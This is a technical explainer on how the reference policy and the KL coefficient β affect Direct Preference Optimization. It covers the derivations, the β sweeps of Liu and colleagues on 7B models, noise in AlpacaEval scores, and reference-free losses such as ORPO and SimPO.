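# How the reference policy and KL strength shape Direct Preference Optimization

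## What the reference policy does in DPO, and how the study tested it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Throughout training, it compares the model with a frozen language model called the reference policy, which is usually a copy of the model made before training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of steering a chatbot by people's judgements. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert dates DPO's spread to the autumn of 2023, when people worked out which data and settings made it work and two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, came out.

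DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains the model to imitate example answers. DPO adds preference pairs, which show which of two passable answers is better. But optimizing too hard for these preferences can damage abilities the model already had, even one as basic as ending an answer at the right point. The reference policy is meant to prevent this, but it is also the model the developer is trying to improve on. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) examines this tension.

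### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

A language model is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, and the reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model. In each pair of answers, y_w is the better one and y_l is the worse one.

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, to turn preference pairs into numbers. The model gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge picks y_w over y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when the reward for y_w is higher by 1, and to 95% when it is higher by 3.

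Classical RLHF fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that are rare under the reference. The penalty matters because the reward is only an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. The estimate can be badly wrong for answers far from those in the set, and without the penalty, training would steer the policy toward those errors. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference.

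This objective has an exact solution. Moving the penalty inside the average and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log[π_θ / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. That would be a KL divergence in its own right if the bottom of the fraction summed to one over all answers. It doesn't, so divide it by its sum, Z(x). The remaining KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

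π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In other words, the best policy is the reference with every answer reweighted by its reward. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to run the equation backwards and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward Z term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains of the reward, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, is the implicit reward. Put the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, and the loss for a pair needs just two quantities. The policy margin Δ_θ is log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and the reference margin Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. Then

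loss = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

DPO doesn't train a reward model, sample during training, or include a KL term in its loss. The reference policy enters the loss as a single number per pair, Δ_ref, and the loss depends only on how far the policy has improved on that number. Lambert points out that the policy can therefore lower the loss while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the probability of the worse one falls faster.

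The implicit reward can also rank a pair correctly while the model still favours the worse answer. Suppose the reference favours the worse answer, with Δ_ref = −10, and training brings the policy to Δ_θ = −5. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still about 150 times more likely to produce the worse answer than the better one. Liu and colleagues give this possible mismatch as a reason for studying the reference.

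### How the reference sets the weight of each pair

The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's parameters is

−β · σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the term in brackets raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The factor in front of the brackets, σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)), is the gradient weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the pair still contributes to the update.

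In standard DPO, the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, so Δ_θ = Δ_ref for every pair, the argument of σ is zero, and every weight is 0.5. A pair gets this weight even if the model already ranks it correctly or incorrectly by a wide margin. The weights start to differ only when the policy moves away from the reference.

How quickly the weight then falls depends on β. Margins are sums over all the tokens (word fragments) of an answer, so shifts of tens of nats (units of the natural logarithm) are normal for long answers. If the policy margin on a pair has grown 22 nats beyond the reference margin, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.10 at β = 0.1, and the pair has little further effect on training. At β = 0.01 the weight is still 0.45, and the gap between the margins would have to reach 220 nats to bring it down to 0.10.

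In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues criticize how DPO handles what they call pessimistic pairs, those on which the reference prefers the worse answer. The gradient on such a pair starts to weaken once the policy favors the better answer more than the reference does, which may be long before the policy ranks the two answers correctly. The gradient's weight falls gradually from one half rather than switching off, and it falls very gradually when β is small. The criticism is still qualitatively right, because the standard for "good enough" comes from the reference's own mistakes.

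### Two readings of β

In the derivation, a larger β penalizes divergence from the reference more heavily, so the policy stays closer to it. At the optimum π_opt, the policy margin equals Δ_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. With a reward gap of one, the margin moves 10 nats from Δ_ref when β = 0.1 and 100 nats when β = 0.01.

Yet *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a larger β as "higher alignment pressure", more or less the opposite of a constraint. The description has a basis, because β also multiplies everything inside the loss and so appears at the front of the gradient. At the start, when every weight is 0.5, the gradient is β/2 times the bracket, so under plain gradient descent a tenfold β makes the first step ten times as large. (Optimisers of the Adam type rescale steps by the recent size of the gradients, which removes a good part of that effect.) A large β therefore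 pushes the policy harder at first, but the push fades after a smaller change from the reference policy. It can be called pressure because of the early push, or a constraint because of where the policy settles.

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho shows β's two roles by writing the loss with two coefficients. In his *Continued musing on DPO*, β multiplies the policy margin and γ multiplies the reference margin. DPO sets γ = β, so β controls both how sharply the loss reacts to the policy and how much the reference margin counts. Liu and colleagues use β in the sense of the derivation, where a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference.

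Even in that sense, β only indirectly controls how far the policy moves. The formula describes the ideal policy under a known reward. A real run stops after some number of steps on a finite set of pairs, so how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and when training stops.

### What the study asked, and with what

The penalty applies to every departure from the reference, which is normally the SFT model that training is supposed to improve. Liu and colleagues say that this can create a "performance ceiling". Under the formula above, the ceiling would be soft, since a small enough β lets the margin move as far as the reward gap requires. Their first question is therefore how strong the constraint should be. They also ask whether DPO needs a reference at all, and whether a better reference model would improve the result.

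The paper first went online in July 2024, was revised in August, and appeared in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a companion volume to the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference.

Most of the experiments start from two public SFT models with about seven billion parameters each. The first, mistral-7b-sft-beta, is Zephyr's starting point and was made by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on a dialogue dataset called UltraChat. The second, tulu-2-7b, is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the Tulu 2 team's own mixture of data. The teams behind both models had already published DPO versions trained with β = 0.1, which Liu and colleagues could use for comparison.

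The preference pairs come from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 instructions, each with four answers from different language models and a GPT-4 score for every answer. The Zephyr team had reduced each set of four to a pair, using the highest-scoring answer as the better one and a random pick from the other three as the worse one. A pair may therefore be a near-tie or an obvious mismatch, and the DPO loss doesn't use the scores that would distinguish the two cases. This stage uses no human preferences, and Liu and colleagues call the setting distillation from stronger models.

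Each run made three passes over the data in batches of 32, roughly 6,000 steps, and took about nine hours on eight GPUs. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. The recipe is the same as Zephyr's except for the choice of checkpoint. The Zephyr team kept the final one after finding that overfitting did not hurt performance, whereas Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and chose one by its loss on held-out pairs.

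They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions (the study counts 804). The trained model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the trained model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model that matched GPT-4 Turbo would score 50. The two SFT models scored 7.57 and 8.50 before DPO training.

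Raw win rates tend to be higher for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model scored 22.9 when asked to be brief and 64.3 when asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the score the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same two prompts scored 41.9 and 51.6, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Liu and colleagues mainly report this length-controlled score.

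### How small a difference the scores can show

Dubois and colleagues computed the correlation of 0.98 over 38 models that ranged from weak to state of the art for their time. It is little evidence that the benchmark can distinguish two copies of one 7B model trained with slightly different β. The DPO study's tables have no error bars, so readers need another source to judge how large a score difference must be to exceed noise.

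Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained models of similar size on the same UltraFeedback data and reported an uncertainty, labeled only "std", for each AlpacaEval 2 score. For length-controlled scores, it is mostly under one point. It is around 0.7 for scores between 13 and 17 and around 0.5 for scores near 10, which are the ranges that matter for the two models in the study.

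AlpacaEval's documentation defines the benchmark's standard error as the error of the average over instructions, and the errors reported for raw win rates fit that definition. A win rate of 20% on 805 yes-or-no verdicts would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 1.18 for a DPO model at 20.0%, and graded verdicts should give a somewhat lower error than yes-or-no ones. The reported errors therefore almost certainly reflect variation from the choice of prompts. They would not include variation from retraining the same model with another random seed.

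Even as a measure of prompt noise, the length-controlled figures look too small. For some of the trained Mistral models they are between 0.06 and 0.15, while the raw figures for the same models are 1.2 to 1.3. Perhaps the regression predicts nearly the same preference for every prompt with these models, which would make the spread tiny without making the score more certain.

If each run has a standard error of 0.7 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about one point, so a gap would need to be near two points to mean much. Using the same prompts for both runs should lower that threshold a little, while variation between training seeds raises it. Pollanen found that changing the seed could flip Mistral-7B from right to wrong on a set of three logic questions, in 200-step runs with β near 0.01. Those runs were too short and the set too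 small to provide an error bar for AlpacaEval 2. The closest the study comes to a repeat is its pair of runs at β = 0.1, which scored 0.6 and 0.2 points above the published Zephyr and Tulu 2 models but used a different rule for choosing the checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues also chose the best β by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark on which they report the result. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. If five values of β were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.7 points, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

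GPT-4 scored the training pairs and GPT-4 Turbo scored the trained models, so a policy that fits the training preferences more closely may score higher partly because it has learned to produce what GPT-4 models rate highly. AlpacaEval's documentation warns of a similar problem, a bias towards models fine-tuned on the evaluator's own model. Human ratings would have been the obvious check, but Liu and colleagues did not collect them because of the cost of covering so many runs. They trained no models larger than 7B, and leave open whether their findings hold at larger scale.

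## How strong the pull towards the reference should be

### What β does to a single pair

Suppose many judges compare the same two answers, and three quarters of them pick the better one. Over all their verdicts, the average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gives the better answer that same 75% chance of winning. For a general share p, this happens at

Δ_θ − Δ_ref = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β.

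With p = 0.75 the logarithm is 1.1, so the ideal policy shifts the margin by 11 nats at β = 0.1 and by 110 nats at β = 0.01. If the reference prefers the worse answer by 20 nats, a modest gap for answers hundreds of tokens long, the ideal policy still prefers that answer by 9 nats at β = 0.1 but prefers the better one by 90 nats at β = 0.01. The ranking flips at a β of about 0.055.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the same optimum and add a caveat about data. Most preference datasets record a single fixed label per pair, as the UltraFeedback pairs do. Taken literally, such a label means p = 1. The logarithm is then infinite, and no finite margin minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows.

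So with real data β doesn't fix where the policy ends up, but it still determines how far the policy must move to reach a given loss. Every pair starts at a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference ranks a pair wrongly by c nats, the policy ranks it correctly only once the pair's loss has fallen to −log σ(βc). In the 20-nat example, the loss must fall to 0.13 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.60 at β = 0.01.

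### The sweep

Liu and colleagues trained both 7B models at five values of β, with the SFT model as the reference each time. They repeated the sweep on a 1.5B Qwen2 model that they had first fine-tuned on UltraChat. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. "Degenerate" marks a model that has no score because its output broke down.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
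| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not run | not run | degenerate |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best β is well below the 0.1 that the Zephyr and Tulu 2 teams had used, and that DPO is sensitive to β around that optimum. The evidence for sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for a lower optimum. A difference has to be about two points to stand out from noise, and Mistral's gain of 2.2 points when β falls from 0.1 to 0.01 is barely larger than that. Its score at 0.01, 16.25, is also the highest of five noisy scores. Tulu gains only 1.1 points from 0.1 to 0.02, which could be noise. The drops below the optimum are bigger. Mistral loses 3.9 points between 0.01 and 0.005. Tulu loses 2.6 between 0.02 and 0.01,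 which leaves it below its score before DPO, and it breaks down at 0.005.

Setting β too high therefore hurt these models much less than setting it too low. A β five or ten times too large lowered their scores by a point or two, while halving the best β lowered them by more than that, and quartering it ruined Tulu's performance. A developer who can do only one run has a decent reason to stay at 0.05 or even 0.1.

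The β at which performance breaks down also varies between models. At 0.005, Mistral still scores almost five points more than before DPO. Qwen2 breaks down at 0.001 but not at 0.005. Liu and colleagues say the Qwen2 run shows a similar trend, and its best β is 0.02, as for Tulu. But its scores all lie within 1.2 points of each other, and its second-best β is 0.005, with lower scores in between, so the run is better evidence for the breakdown than for a peak at 0.02.

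### The best ranker is not the best writer

Going by the worked example, a smaller β should let the policy correct more of the reference's wrong rankings. Liu and colleagues checked this on held-out UltraFeedback pairs by counting how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly and how often the policy itself gives the better answer the higher probability.

| β | Policy, Mistral | Policy, Tulu | Implicit reward, Mistral | Implicit reward, Tulu |
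|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 43.5% | 43.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 53.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The implicit reward's accuracy hardly changes with β, while the policy's accuracy rises steeply as β falls. (The paper's text describes a "positive correlation" between β and the policy's accuracy, which contradicts both the table and the rest of the same sentence, where a small β is needed to get above 50%.) At β = 0.1, the two accuracies for Mistral differ by 22 points, so on at least 22% of pairs the policy has moved in the right direction from the reference but still ranks the worse answer higher. At β = 0.005, the difference is 6 points.

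Chen and colleagues found this gap first. They measured the published Zephyr and Tulu 2 DPO models on another dataset, where the share of raters behind each preference is known, and both ranked 42% of pairs correctly. Perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would have given at least 90% for any β they considered. In one of their own training runs, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest.

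Answer length explains much of why these accuracies fall below 50%. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and the better answer is usually the longer one. When answers are scored by probability per token, the same two models rank 54% and 53% of pairs correctly. Part of the improvement at small β may therefore come from the policy learning to favor long answers.

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't mean that a model writes better answers. Mistral ranks best at 0.005, where its score has dropped to 12.36. The best ranker in the Tulu series is the degenerate model, which puts 68% of pairs in the right order but can't produce a usable answer. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to their starting point, but as the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising and the win rate fell. The two can diverge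 because ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on the answers the policy generates. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far harms writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

### Which tokens move

To see what goes wrong in the writing, Liu and colleagues compared the Mistral models with their reference by averaging each vocabulary token's change in log-probability over the validation set. Most tokens became somewhat less likely. A small group moved much further, and that group grew as β shrank. The log-probability of some of these tokens fell by 10 nats, making them about 22,000 times less likely.

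Among tokens that occur at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to stop writing, had the largest drop in probability. The drop was larger at smaller β, and the answers grew longer. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were three quarters longer than before DPO.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which suggests why nothing stops the probability of the end-of-sequence token from drifting. If both answers end with this token and the policy lowers its log-probability by 10 nats in each, the two changes cancel. The margin and the loss stay the same, but the model has become much worse at stopping.

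Liu and colleagues suggest that these extreme shifts partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to β. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. They published the token analysis for Mistral, which never broke down in the sweep, and nobody has shown that the same shifts caused Tulu to break down at β = 0.005.

### A constraint that covers only the answers in the data

The cancellation is one example of a more general problem, which is that DPO can fail to keep the policy close to the reference. The KL penalty in the original objective averages over answers sampled from the policy. DPO never samples from the policy, so it compares the policy and reference only on answers in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can fit the implicit reward almost perfectly on those answers and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference.

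Their proof uses a case with three possible answers, shown here with example numbers. The reference splits its probability evenly between the first two answers, which make up the data, and gives none to the third. The first two deserve equal rewards, so the ideal policy is the reference. If the policy's implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both, the difference between them is still zero, so the loss on the pair doesn't change. But an error of 0.01 in the reward is an error of 0.01/β in log-probability. At β = 0.1, each of the two answers loses about 10% of its probability, and the third answer gets that 10%. At β = 0.01, the third answer gets 63%. A smaller β lets the policy move further where the data support it, but it also turns small reward errors into large amounts of probability on answers that nobody compared.

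Classical RLHF has a guarantee against this. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such bound. Its divergence is finite in practice, because a language model gives every string some probability, but it can be large. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ended up with a KL divergence of 69 nats from its reference, compared with 49 when Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers.

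### Later sweeps

The best support for a β below 0.1 comes from the baselines in *Pre-DPO* (2025). To compare their own method fairly with ordinary DPO, Pan, Shen and colleagues tuned DPO over seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0. The best value was 0.005 for two models that they had fine-tuned from base models themselves, and 0.01 and 0.05 for two ready-made instruction-tuned models. Since 0.005 was the smallest value they tried, the optimum for the first two models may be lower still.

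0.005 was the value that broke Tulu in Liu and colleagues' sweep. The amount of training may account for some of the difference. Pan and colleagues made one pass over the data in batches of 128, roughly 500 updates, while Liu and colleagues made about 6,000 updates on smaller batches. With fixed labels, the loss always falls as the margin grows, so a model under a weak constraint has less time to degrade in a shorter run. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

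The learning rate matters as well, because β multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that at a fixed learning rate a smaller β doesn't always move the policy further from the reference. He treats training on a pair as finished once the gradient, β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), drops below some tolerance τ. Under this rule, the policy stays at the reference if β is below 2τ. As β increases beyond that, the distance from the reference grows until β is near 4.6τ, then declines. His runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using plain gradient descent, show the same pattern. The policy barely moved at β = 0.0005, and the KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

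Optimisers of the Adam type partly hide the effect, although Kruzhilov still finds it with one of them at very small β. Liu and colleagues' runs appear to lie well above the peak, because the policy's ranking accuracy and the token shifts both keep growing all the way down to 0.005. Their models failed from moving too far. But every optimum in these sweeps belongs to one combination of β, learning rate and training length, and a developer who changes either of the other two should expect the best β to change. Kruzhilov also found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold, so the validation loss is a poor guide for choosing between values of β. (Liu and colleagues used it only to choose checkpoints within a run, where the problem doesn't arise.)

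Pollanen tested thirteen values of β on three 7B base models and found that the best value depends on what the test measures. Mistral followed a required format best at β = 0.0005, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at 0.02. Pollanen also reports that Mistral did worse on logic questions after 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 than after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. He interprets this as lasting damage from the larger β. However, the two-stage runs had twice as much training, and he did not compare them with a run of 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra steps alone could explain the difference.

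Online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy throughout training, seems to tolerate an even weaker pull. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories at five values of β. The peak Elo rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at 0.002, the smallest value they tried, though it fell slightly between 0.02 and 0.01. This fits Song and colleagues' account, because the pairs now consist of answers the policy itself writes, which leaves it less room to change in ways the pairs don't cover. Still, the ratings come from a single 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and a model can earn a high rating from it while writing stories with little variety. In one of the paper's main runs, at β = 0.02, 94% of the top-rated model's stories opened with the same line.

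One recent result seems to point the other way. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) describes DPO on pairs that a model had judged for itself, and the verdicts were quite noisy. The share of problems solved at the first attempt was 5.06% at β = 0.1 and 13.56% at β = 5, the largest value in the sweep. A stronger pull makes sense when labels are noisy, because the policy has less to gain from fitting them.

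The strength of the pull at β = 5 depends on whether the loss normalises for length. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over the answer, so a pair's weight would fall to 0.1 after the margin had moved by just 0.44 nats, and the policy would hardly train. Some losses divide each log-probability by the length of the answer, so the same 0.44 nats would be an average per token, or about 110 nats over an answer of 250 tokens. SimPO, a length-normalised loss without a reference, has a best β of 2.5 in all four of Pan and colleagues' settings, which corresponds to 0.01 in standard DPO for answers of 250 tokens. Anyone copying a β from a published recipe needs to check whether the recipe's loss is length-normalised.

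### A separate β for each pair

A single β treats pairs of nearly equal answers the same as pairs in which one answer is clearly better, so several methods vary it. β-DPO adjusts β during training according to the quality of the data. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets it for each pair before training. Three language models rate how much the two answers differ and their confidence that the label is right. The product of the two ratings sets β, from 0.03 for doubtful pairs to 0.3 for clear ones.

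He et al. describe a larger β as enforcing a clear preference more strongly, but it pushes the policy harder only at the start. Once both margins have moved about 10 nats from the reference, a doubtful pair at β = 0.03 pushes harder than a clear one at β = 0.3. In a long run, the scheme could let the policy move further from the reference on doubtful pairs than on clear ones.

The method did about as well as DPO with one tuned β. Its best version gained 1.07 and 0.10 points on two models and lost 0.61 and 1.34 on two others. However, He and colleagues tuned the baseline over only three values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all above the range where Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues found their optima. They also picked the best of several combinations of annotator and prompt for each model. They tested random values of β from the same range as well, and the version that combines all the annotators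 scored between 0.8 and 2.2 points higher on the three models where they ran both. The ratings therefore seem to carry some useful information, but it is still unknown whether using them works better than a single β of 0.01.

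## Whether DPO needs a reference at all

Even a very small β leaves the reference margin in the loss. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with two other losses to see what the reference contributes. One drops the reference margin, and the other computes it from a different distribution.

### Rewarding the answer's own probability

Removing the reference from DPO's implicit reward leaves β · log π_θ(y|x), and the loss for a pair becomes

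−log σ(βΔ_θ).

This is the DPO loss with Δ_ref set to zero for every pair. The gradient weight becomes σ(−βΔ_θ), so a pair the policy ranks wrongly keeps a weight above one half, no matter how far the policy has already moved.

DPO's loss comes from maximising reward minus a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues show that this one comes from maximising reward plus an entropy bonus,

E[r(x, y)] + β · H(π_θ),

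where the entropy H is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The proof repeats DPO's derivation without π_ref. The quantity to minimise is now the average of log π_θ(y|x) − r(x, y)/β, which equals KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), where

π_opt(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y. As in DPO, we solve for the reward in terms of the best policy, π_opt, which gives β · log π_opt(y|x) + β · log Z(x). The second term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards.

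The weak point is Z(x), which may be infinite without a reference. In DPO, the reference's probabilities weight the sum and add up to one, so the sum is finite for any bounded reward. Without a reference, the sum is unweighted and covers infinitely many possible answers. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by 32,000. If the reward depended only on length, it would have to fall by more than 10.4β per token to keep the sum finite (10.4 is the natural logarithm of 32,000). At β = 100, which worked best in the study, that is more than 1,000 units of reward per token, when a gap of 3 units already means a 95% chance of winning.

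Liu and colleagues don't discuss this condition. It also limits their second proof, that any reward equals β times the log-probability of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. No policy matches a reward that stays between 0 and 1 however long the answer is. Capping the length repairs both proofs, but then maximising entropy favours long answers. Of all the strings of up to 500 tokens, only about one in 32,000 is shorter than 500, so a policy that maximised entropy alone would nearly always produce a 500-token answer.

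### Rewarding the probability of the prompt

The second loss rewards an answer for how likely it makes the prompt, p(x|y). Bayes' theorem turns this into quantities that language models can supply:

p(x|y) = π_θ(y|x) · p(x) / p(y).

The factor p(x) is the same for both answers and cancels. Liu and colleagues use the frozen SFT model for p(y), the probability of the answer without any prompt. The reward is then β · log[π_θ(y|x)/p(y)], up to a term that cancels. It is lower for stock phrases that are likely after any prompt and higher for text that this prompt makes more likely.

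This is DPO with the same SFT model as the reference, but without the prompt in the reference's input. Comparing it with standard DPO tests whether the reference should be conditioned on the prompt. Only the first loss tests whether training needs a reference.

### The results on Mistral

The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score for each loss at its best β.

| Loss | Score | Average answer length | Best β |
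|---|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 7.57 | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 359 | 0.01 |
| likelihood of the prompt | 13.63 | 389 | 0.01 |
| probability of the answer, no reference | 12.84 | 745 | 100 |

DPO's leads of 2.6 and 3.4 points both exceed the roughly two points needed to distinguish a difference from noise. Liu and colleagues also rank the likelihood loss above the loss without a reference, but that gap is only 0.8 points. They made the comparison only on Mistral.

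The difference in length is much more striking. Without a reference, the answers are twice as long as DPO's, which Liu and colleagues suggest may come from overfitting to the annotators' preference for long answers. In their sample outputs, each model gives a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The model trained without a reference adds a list of toppings and six ways to combine them, including peanuts with qaat (khat, a stimulant leaf). The likelihood model's recipe needs only flour, water and salt.

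### Why β = 100 might work

The best β without a reference is 100, which is 10,000 times the best β for DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy helps prevent degenerate output. But if training had come close to the optimum of the entropy objective at this β, the reward would hardly matter. An answer with a reward 3 units higher would be only 3% more likely, and the model would write nearly random strings. Since the model wrote recipes instead, training must have stopped far from that optimum.

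The gradient weight offers a simpler explanation. At β = 100, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a tenth of a nat has a weight of almost 1, and one that it ranks correctly by a tenth of a nat has a weight of 0.00005. Training on a pair therefore stops almost as soon as the ranking is right. At β = 0.01, the weight would stay substantial until the margin reached hundreds of nats, and margins that large require big changes to the model, which seem to make DPO fail at small β. This explanation assumes an optimiser that rescales its steps, because a plain gradient step at β = 100 would be enormous. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other, though measuring the entropy of models trained at several values of β would be a start.

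The same weights may explain the long answers. Before training, Mistral misranks more than half of the held-out pairs, largely because the better answer is often the longer one. At β = 100, the misranked pairs would start with nearly full weight and the rest with almost none, so the model would begin by training almost entirely on examples in which the longer answer is preferred. DPO subtracts Δ_ref, which gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5, whichever answer is longer. If so, much of the reference's role is to correct for length, and another length correction could replace it.

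Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the end-of-sequence token, whose probability DPO also lowers. For each loss, they computed the token's average log-probability and how much it differed between better and worse answers. Without a reference, the token's probabilities were more extreme overall but differed less between better and worse answers. They conclude that the reference stabilises the model. The pattern fits the lengths in the table, but they averaged these figures over different values of β. The averages therefore mix well-tuned and badly tuned models, and may not describe the models with the best scores.

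### The comparison with ORPO

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO with ORPO, a published method that needs no reference. Let p be the answer's probability averaged geometrically over its tokens, and let its odds be p/(1 − p). The ORPO loss is

−log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)).

The first term of ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate the better answer, as SFT does, and the second compares the two answers. This lets ORPO start from a base model, without a separate SFT stage.

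ORPO's score of 14.7 came from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, so another team had trained that model with its own settings. Liu and colleagues' DPO model scored 16.25 in the best of five runs, 1.55 points higher. At the usual β of 0.1 it scored 14.03, below ORPO, so the two methods are roughly tied. One version of the paper's abstract described its comparisons as "demonstrating DPO's superiority", and a later version added "in this controlled setting". The narrower claim is right, but it fits the two losses that Liu and colleagues trained themselves better than it fits ORPO.

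Gorbatovski and colleagues later ran a fairer test on Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO scored 14.8 in its original one-stage form. When they ran SFT first and then trained with only ORPO's comparison term, ORPO scored 24.1 and DPO scored 23.4, though DPO had a somewhat better raw win rate, 20.0 to 17.8. ORPO's one-stage design had hurt its performance much more than its lack of a reference had.

### SimPO and the correction for length

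Liu and colleagues did not run SimPO, which became the best-known loss without a reference. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published it in May 2024, two months before the study appeared. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and γ is a target margin. With γ = 0 and no division by length, this is the first loss in the study.

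Dividing by length matters a great deal. Suppose a policy gives every token a log-probability of −1, and the better answer has 300 tokens and the worse one 200. The worse answer's total log-probability is 100 nats higher, but the averages per token are equal. Apart from γ, SimPO would start with the two answers tied, while the study's loss would start with a large error to correct. Liu and colleagues note that Meng and colleagues stressed the importance of this normalisation. The score of 12.84 is therefore weak evidence against SimPO.

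SimPO has a practical advantage over DPO because training needs only one model in memory. It also addresses the mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities. A deployed model generates text from those probabilities without using the reference, so Meng and colleagues argued for training on them directly.

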